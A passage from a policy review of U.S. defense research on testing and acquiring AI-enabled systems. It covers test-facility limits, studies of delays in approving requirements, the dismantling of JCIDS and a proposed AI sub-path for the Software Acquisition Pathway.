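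Faster analysis won't help a program that cannot book a test facility. For the second-year study, researchers spoke with staff from seven facilities about electronic warfare systems that learn, such as those that adapt to unfamiliar radar signals. The facilities were booked year-round. Most tests lasted a few weeks and allowed only a couple of thousand runs, so the 1,196 trials in the illustration would take up much of a typical visit. Developers of three such learning systems had moved or were moving to some form of flight testing, which is realistic but less rigorous than laboratory trials.

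The team recommended that the operational test office study how realistic a laboratory test needs to be. It also asked for guidance on adaptive testing, in which testers use the results so far to choose the next run. The researchers thought identifying the few features of the environment that matter could save facilities millions of dollars in upgrades.

The second-year companion volume, *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition* (Freeman and Kerr, 2025), adds little to this account. It summarizes the same lines of research and policy work as the main second-year report. The team completed it in September 2024, and AIRC released it in January 2025.

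### What reached policy and practice

AIRC's clearest influence was on policy for operational testing. The researchers reviewed and edited six of the operational test office's draft documents. They also planned guides to help testers follow them. Freeman also did a technical review of the CDAO's comments on a draft manual. According to Freeman and Kerr, the test office had incorporated many of the team's recommendations into forthcoming guidance, but they do not say which ones. In December 2024 the Department issued a new instruction on operational and live-fire testing, along with supporting manuals, including DoD Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

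The tools got as far as demonstrations and delivery. In August 2024, the team gave the operational test office web applications for Bayesian analysis, which it described as prototypes. In September, it distributed CODEX with tutorials at a workshop. The digital test plan represented a sanitized plan for a real radar, but the researchers recommended trying it on an active program.

The strongest connection between these AI methods and a real program is Project Maven, the Department's effort to use AI to analyze imagery. Researchers originally developed the inclusion and exclusion experiment for Maven and demonstrated it on restricted radar images, which is evidence that the method can work on military data. Neither annual report describes a program that used AIRC's methods to approve a model update, or measures how much testing those methods saved in service.

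The Department's February 2025 guidebook came from a different office, which oversees developmental testing. It agrees with AIRC that testers should join a project early, evaluate the training data as well as the model, and keep testing after the system is fielded. Both also support the Integrated Decision Support Key, a planning tool that links each program decision to the test evidence it requires.

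The guidebook gives more prominence to formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties, while AIRC's reports focus more on statistical methods for reusing test results. The guidebook postpones emerging issues in testing generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The CODEX team also left language models and reinforcement learning to future research.

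The similarities do not show that AIRC shaped the guidebook. Staff from the developmental test office attended an AIRC planning workshop in June 2024, but the guidebook's summary and introduction do not mention AIRC, and the Department of Defense presents the guidebook's advice as the consensus of the testing community.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office, AIRC's sponsor, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The office kept its legal duties, but it has fewer people to write guides or help programs try new methods. Jeremy Werner, its former chief scientist and a sponsor of the AIRC work, has also left. The 2026 agenda for ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a meeting of test specialists, lists him as an employee of the engineering software company Cadence.

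## Do the requirements process and acquisition pathways suit AI?

Until 2025, most defense programs outside the faster pathways needed a requirement approved through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) before they could begin, and the best available AI model could change while they waited. Two AIRC studies examined these delays, but both covered defense buying in general and neither followed an AI program.

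### Two years to approve a requirement

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress told the Department to find ways to approve requirements faster, and the Department asked AIRC to model the process. Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)*, used records of how long each of 20 Navy requirements documents submitted between 2016 and 2021 spent at each step. The documents themselves were classified, so the researchers couldn't tell a simple purchase from a complicated one.

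A program typically needed two documents, one establishing that the military had a gap only new equipment could fill and another setting out what the equipment had to do. No record followed a single program through both, so the team ran a simulation 1,000 times, drawing a random duration for each step based on the shortest, average and longest times in the records. In the simulation, the first document took 516 days on average and the second 336, for a total of 852 days, excluding the study of alternatives that comes between them. The Department's targets for reviewing and approving the two documents were 67 and 103 days, respectively.

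The team then simulated two other processes.

| Process | Average time (days) |
|---|---|
| Two separate documents (the existing process) | 852 |
| One document, approved in outline and updated later | 444 |
| A short form based on one used by Special Operations Command | 309 |

They recommended the single document for the largest programs and the short form for the rest, starting with pilots in each military service. A smaller change, dealing faster with comments from the joint review, needed no new policy and could save the Department more than 100 days on the first document, about a quarter of the total. Interviews suggested that the process was slow because officers often wrote requirements as an extra duty during a short posting, nobody enforced the deadlines, and no single organization was responsible for the whole process.

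The study's evidence that approval was slow is stronger than its estimates of how much time the alternatives would save. Its appendix gives 442 and 329 days for the two alternatives, while the study elsewhere gives 444 and 309. For the 444-day average, it also reports a minimum of 59 days, a maximum of 630 and a standard deviation of 274, which is impossible because the standard deviation can't exceed 268 with that average and range. The underlying data may also be weak, since GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) had already found that the Joint Staff, which ran JCIDS, lacked reliable data on how well the process was working.

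A second AIRC study, *Improving the Process for Developing Capability Requirements* (McGrath, Schlomer and Mansouri, 2023), was released in March 2024. It tested whether Special Operations Command's short form was faster than the command's full-length documents. The short form was 12 pages instead of 45, and approval took 85 days on average, compared with 157 for the full-length documents. Drafting took about 60 more days for the short form and 90 to 120 for the long one, so the short form took a little over half as long overall.

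The comparison uses only five full-length documents and 13 short ones (the report's summary says 15). The command used the short form for Middle Tier programs, which may have been simpler to begin with. McGrath and colleagues also compare the 85 days with the Navy's 336, but the Navy figure came from the simulation, not from observed approvals of 20 comparable documents. The researchers were also not entirely independent of the process they assessed. Special Operations Command co-sponsored the second study, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2023) identifies Donald Schlomer, who worked on both studies, as an acquisition policy manager at the command.

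When the team took its results to the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, it learned that each had already created a short form for its own Middle Tier programs. The researchers therefore recommended that the Joint Staff accept these forms for every program below the "major" threshold, which was then $525 million in research and development or $3.065 billion in procurement, in fiscal 2020 dollars. Each service would approve its own requirements, and the Joint Staff would join the review when a system had to work with other services' systems. The Department had about 100 programs in its top size category and more than 800 below it.

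Despite those numbers, the benefit for AI would have been limited, because Congress had already exempted the Middle Tier from JCIDS and a Department instruction gave the Software Acquisition Pathway a similar exemption. An AI program on either pathway did not face the 852-day process. The delay mattered more for a model inside a larger system, such as a fighter aircraft, but the second study's main recommendation did not cover major programs. The first study mentions AI only as a possible drafting aid, in what the team called a "TurboTax for JCIDS".

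Engineers and testers told the researchers they preferred the short form because it left them more room for judgment and trade-offs. That would help an AI program whose staff can't know in advance how accurate the model will be. But a 12-page document could easily leave out the details needed to interpret an accuracy target.

### Agile methods for more than software

Agile development means building a product in short cycles and revising the plan after each one. DevSecOps is a similar approach to software that combines development, security and operations, and automates much of the testing and release. According to the Systems Engineering Research Center's *Research Highlight* (2021), which announced the AIRC study, Congress wanted to know whether the Department could use these methods to manage programs that were not mainly about software.

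Gregg Vesonder and Nicole Hutchison of Stevens led the work. They found that companies had used these methods successfully on hardware and on hardware combined with software, while the Department had hardly used them beyond software. AIRC summarizes their advice as greater agility in contracting, requirements and funding. They also wanted the Department to connect agile projects with its move to digital engineering, and to use leadership and incentives to overcome a risk-averse culture. In April 2023, AIRC and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute held a two-day workshop to share the findings with practitioners and collect more examples (Acquisition Innovation Research Center, 2025).

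The advice could suit an AI-enabled drone, although it was not written for AI. An agile contract could pay for regular retraining instead of one finished model. The requirement could state the mission and let the program office revise the accuracy targets as it learned what the model could do.

Funding is harder to adapt. Philip Antón notes in another AIRC paper that the Department's budget process takes more than two years, so a program may have to request retraining money before the model exists. Congress has let some programs try a single software budget, known as BA-8, in place of separate accounts for development, purchase and maintenance. In their data strategy, Antón and colleagues suggest pilot applications of BA-8. With a single budget, a program wouldn't have to decide whether retraining counts as development or maintenance, though the budget wouldn't necessarily cover the drone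 itself.

### The end of JCIDS

Congress returned to the subject in the fiscal 2024 authorization act, which required the Defense Department to streamline its requirements process, with a focus on programs below the threshold for major programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Senate's version of the bill had also called for a "rapid, dynamic, and iterative" approach to requirements for software, AI and data.

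Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in an August 2025 memo on reforming the joint requirements process, which ordered the Joint Staff to begin dismantling JCIDS. He also told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the military board at the top of the process, to stop, as far as the law allowed, approving the services' requirements. The council would instead identify and rank the most important operational problems facing the joint force.

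The memo set up three mechanisms to act on that list. A Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board connects the top problems to the budget. A Mission Engineering and Integration Activity brings in industry early and runs experiments on possible solutions. A Joint Acceleration Reserve sets aside money for promising solutions.

AIRC had also proposed letting the services approve most of their own requirements, but that doesn't show that its studies influenced the decision. In 2020, the research organization MITRE had called for rewriting the JCIDS manual from scratch, and Congress had pressed for change in two authorization acts. AIRC's plan was also more modest, because it kept JCIDS for major programs and let the council step in on smaller ones. *Modernizing Defense Requirements for the 21st Century*, an essay in a defense acquisition newsletter, mentions AIRC's proposals and criticizes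 most reform efforts for keeping the existing process in a different form.

The change removes a layer of approval for AI programs that were not already exempt. The services still have their own reviews, which the essay describes as copies of the joint process. Faster approval also does not help an official write a good requirement for a model. Writing one well depends on the guidance available once a program is under way.

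### A fictional targeting system on the Software Acquisition Pathway

The most direct test of whether a pathway suits AI comes from outside AIRC. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Software Acquisition Pathway gives a program office the information it needs. Lugo and Davis are both at Purdue, which takes part in AIRC projects, but they don't name AIRC or any other funder in their acknowledgments.

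They invented two programs. The first is a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a human making the final decision. It has to run on local computers in places with poor communications. The second is an ordinary flight-planning program that calculates fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions. It served as a comparison, because a gap that appeared only in the targeting case was more likely to be about AI than about software in general.

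The study covers the pathway's planning phase, when a program writes its strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software. Lugo and Davis collected 20 policy and guidance documents that a program office might use and followed both programs through five areas of planning. For each area, they identified the plans the office had to write and what the guidance required them to contain. They rated the guidance "explicit" if an office could act on it directly, "partial" if relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

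For training data, for example, the targeting program needs a protection plan, an intellectual property strategy and a data strategy. The protection rules help prevent data theft but don't ensure the data is fit for training. The intellectual property rules direct the office to plan early for the rights it will need. The data guidance gives general principles of good management. None of them specifies what the office must record about where the training data came from, how well it was labeled or which version trained which model, so the rating for training data is "partial".

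| Planning area | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Origin, labeling quality and versions of training data; what the contractor must deliver for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is separate from the main testing rules |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model, software and settings |
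| Support after fielding | Partial | When a decline in performance should trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review covering limits on use and human override |

The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. Its data came from established providers, and its calculations were repeatable, so ordinary version control and software testing could handle most changes.

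The gaps could cause problems for the targeting system. A program might buy the right to retrain the model but lack the labels and records needed to do it. If the system picked a wrong target, investigators without a complete record of the release might be unable to tell whether a software attack, poisoned training data or a tampered model caused the error. An office with no rule for when to retrain might treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the necessary checks.

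Testing got the highest rating because the pathway requires a test strategy and the CDAO has published advice on what an AI test strategy should contain. That advice covers statistical measures of performance and the conditions in which a model can be expected to work. An office that doesn't know about the advice could still write a test plan suited only to conventional software. Human oversight got a lower rating, even though the Department has published much about responsible AI, because the pathway requires no document or review in which a program must apply that guidance.

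### Would an AI sub-path help?

The Software Acquisition Pathway has one sub-path for applications and another for software embedded in equipment. Lugo and Davis propose a third for AI. A program on the AI sub-path would add an annex on training and evaluation data to its data strategy. It would state in its support strategy what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version or a new approval. It would also have to keep a record connecting data versions to model weights, and show how it would apply the responsible-AI rules.

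Lugo and Davis mainly argue that an office can't ask a contractor for something it doesn't know it needs. Experienced staff could add retraining rules to their own plans, but other offices would depend on whatever the contractor offered. They think AI needs more detailed guidance than conventional software does because AI practice is still developing.

The same fact could support the opposite conclusion, since detailed rules for a young technology may soon be out of date. More required content would also slow down a pathway designed for speed. The proposal partly avoids the problem of outdated rules by having each program set its own triggers instead of fixing one accuracy threshold for everyone. It does less to prevent delay, and AIRC's requirements studies show how quickly the time spent writing and reviewing documents adds up.

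Lugo and Davis's evidence for the sub-path comes from testing documents, not real programs, so it can't show how often these gaps cause a failure or whether experienced offices already fill them. One of the two made all the ratings because he had the defense acquisition experience, and no second person checked whether he rated consistently.

The targeting system differs from the flight planner in its potential to kill people as well as in its use of AI, so some of the gap in human oversight might also appear in a conventional targeting program. Targeting software that follows fixed rules would have been a better comparison for that part of the study.

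The rating for support after fielding may be too generous because it relies heavily on a memo that does not apply to AI bought as part of a national security system, a category that includes weapons. The memo, M-25-22, was issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025 and covers how federal agencies should buy AI. It supports contract terms for continued monitoring, test data that the agency controls, and standards that a new version must meet before release. A real targeting program could use these terms but would not have to, so it would have less binding guidance than the study assumes.

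The findings also apply to only some of the AI the Department buys. It licenses much of its generative AI as commercial products, as with its GenAI.mil service, and Lugo and Davis caution that their results may not apply to these purchases. The sub-path would matter most for models built into military systems, where the program office is responsible for integrating, testing and updating them.

### Who is responsible for guidance on buying AI?

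AIRC addressed its advice on requirements to the Joint Staff and its advice on testing to the operational test office. It has recommended much less for the CDAO to do. The clearest public list of who should do what is in *Implementing the DoD's Digital Data Strategy for Acquisition and Sustainment* (Nix, Beanblossom and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the Department manages information about its purchases.

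The team reviewed more than 30 modernization projects and more than 40 data platforms. Many worked well separately, but they used different standards and often couldn't share data. The researchers modeled which data supports which acquisition decision, then made recommendations in six areas and suggested offices to lead them. Most of the work would go to the Acquisition and Sustainment office's policy and innovation staff, who sponsored the study, and to an existing group that governs acquisition data.

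Nix and colleagues name the CDAO as a possible lead for one short-term recommendation, which is to fit the decision model into existing designs for sharing data. The CDAO would work on this with the policy and innovation staff and the Department's chief information officer. Nix and colleagues also want the CDAO represented in discussions of those designs and in separate discussions of policies, standards and incentives. None of the report's recommendations is about buying AI. The closest is a pilot, assigned to the policy and innovation staff, that would use language processing to search budget documents for new data projects.

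GAO, by contrast, recommended in June 2023 that the CDAO lead the writing of department-wide guidance on buying AI, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then prepare versions for their own programs. It had found that the Department had no such guidance and no timeline for writing any. The CDAO had doubts about issuing department-wide guidance.

The office has done more on testing and responsible use. The documents Lugo and Davis collected in November 2025 include a CDAO toolkit for responsible AI and two CDAO publications on testing. They include no general CDAO guide to buying AI, so Lugo and Davis had to use the White House memo, which makes an exception for national security systems.

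The Department's January 2026 AI strategy gave the CDAO a more direct role in purchasing. Hegseth wants the Department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for buying them. He also told the CDAO to develop benchmarks of model objectivity for use in purchasing decisions. The Acquisition and Sustainment office was to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services.

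These instructions cover how fast the Department gets a model and what it may do with the model. They don't specify what training records a program office should demand or when a fielded model needs retraining. The 30-day goal could make the testing problem worse, since an office replacing its model that quickly has little time to find out which earlier test results still apply.

In its more recent *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, GAO urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and use them in later ones. Lugo and Davis want the Department to do this at fixed review points in the pathway, with the CDAO or the Defense Acquisition University in charge, so that an office buying its first model can learn from an office that has already had to retrain its model.
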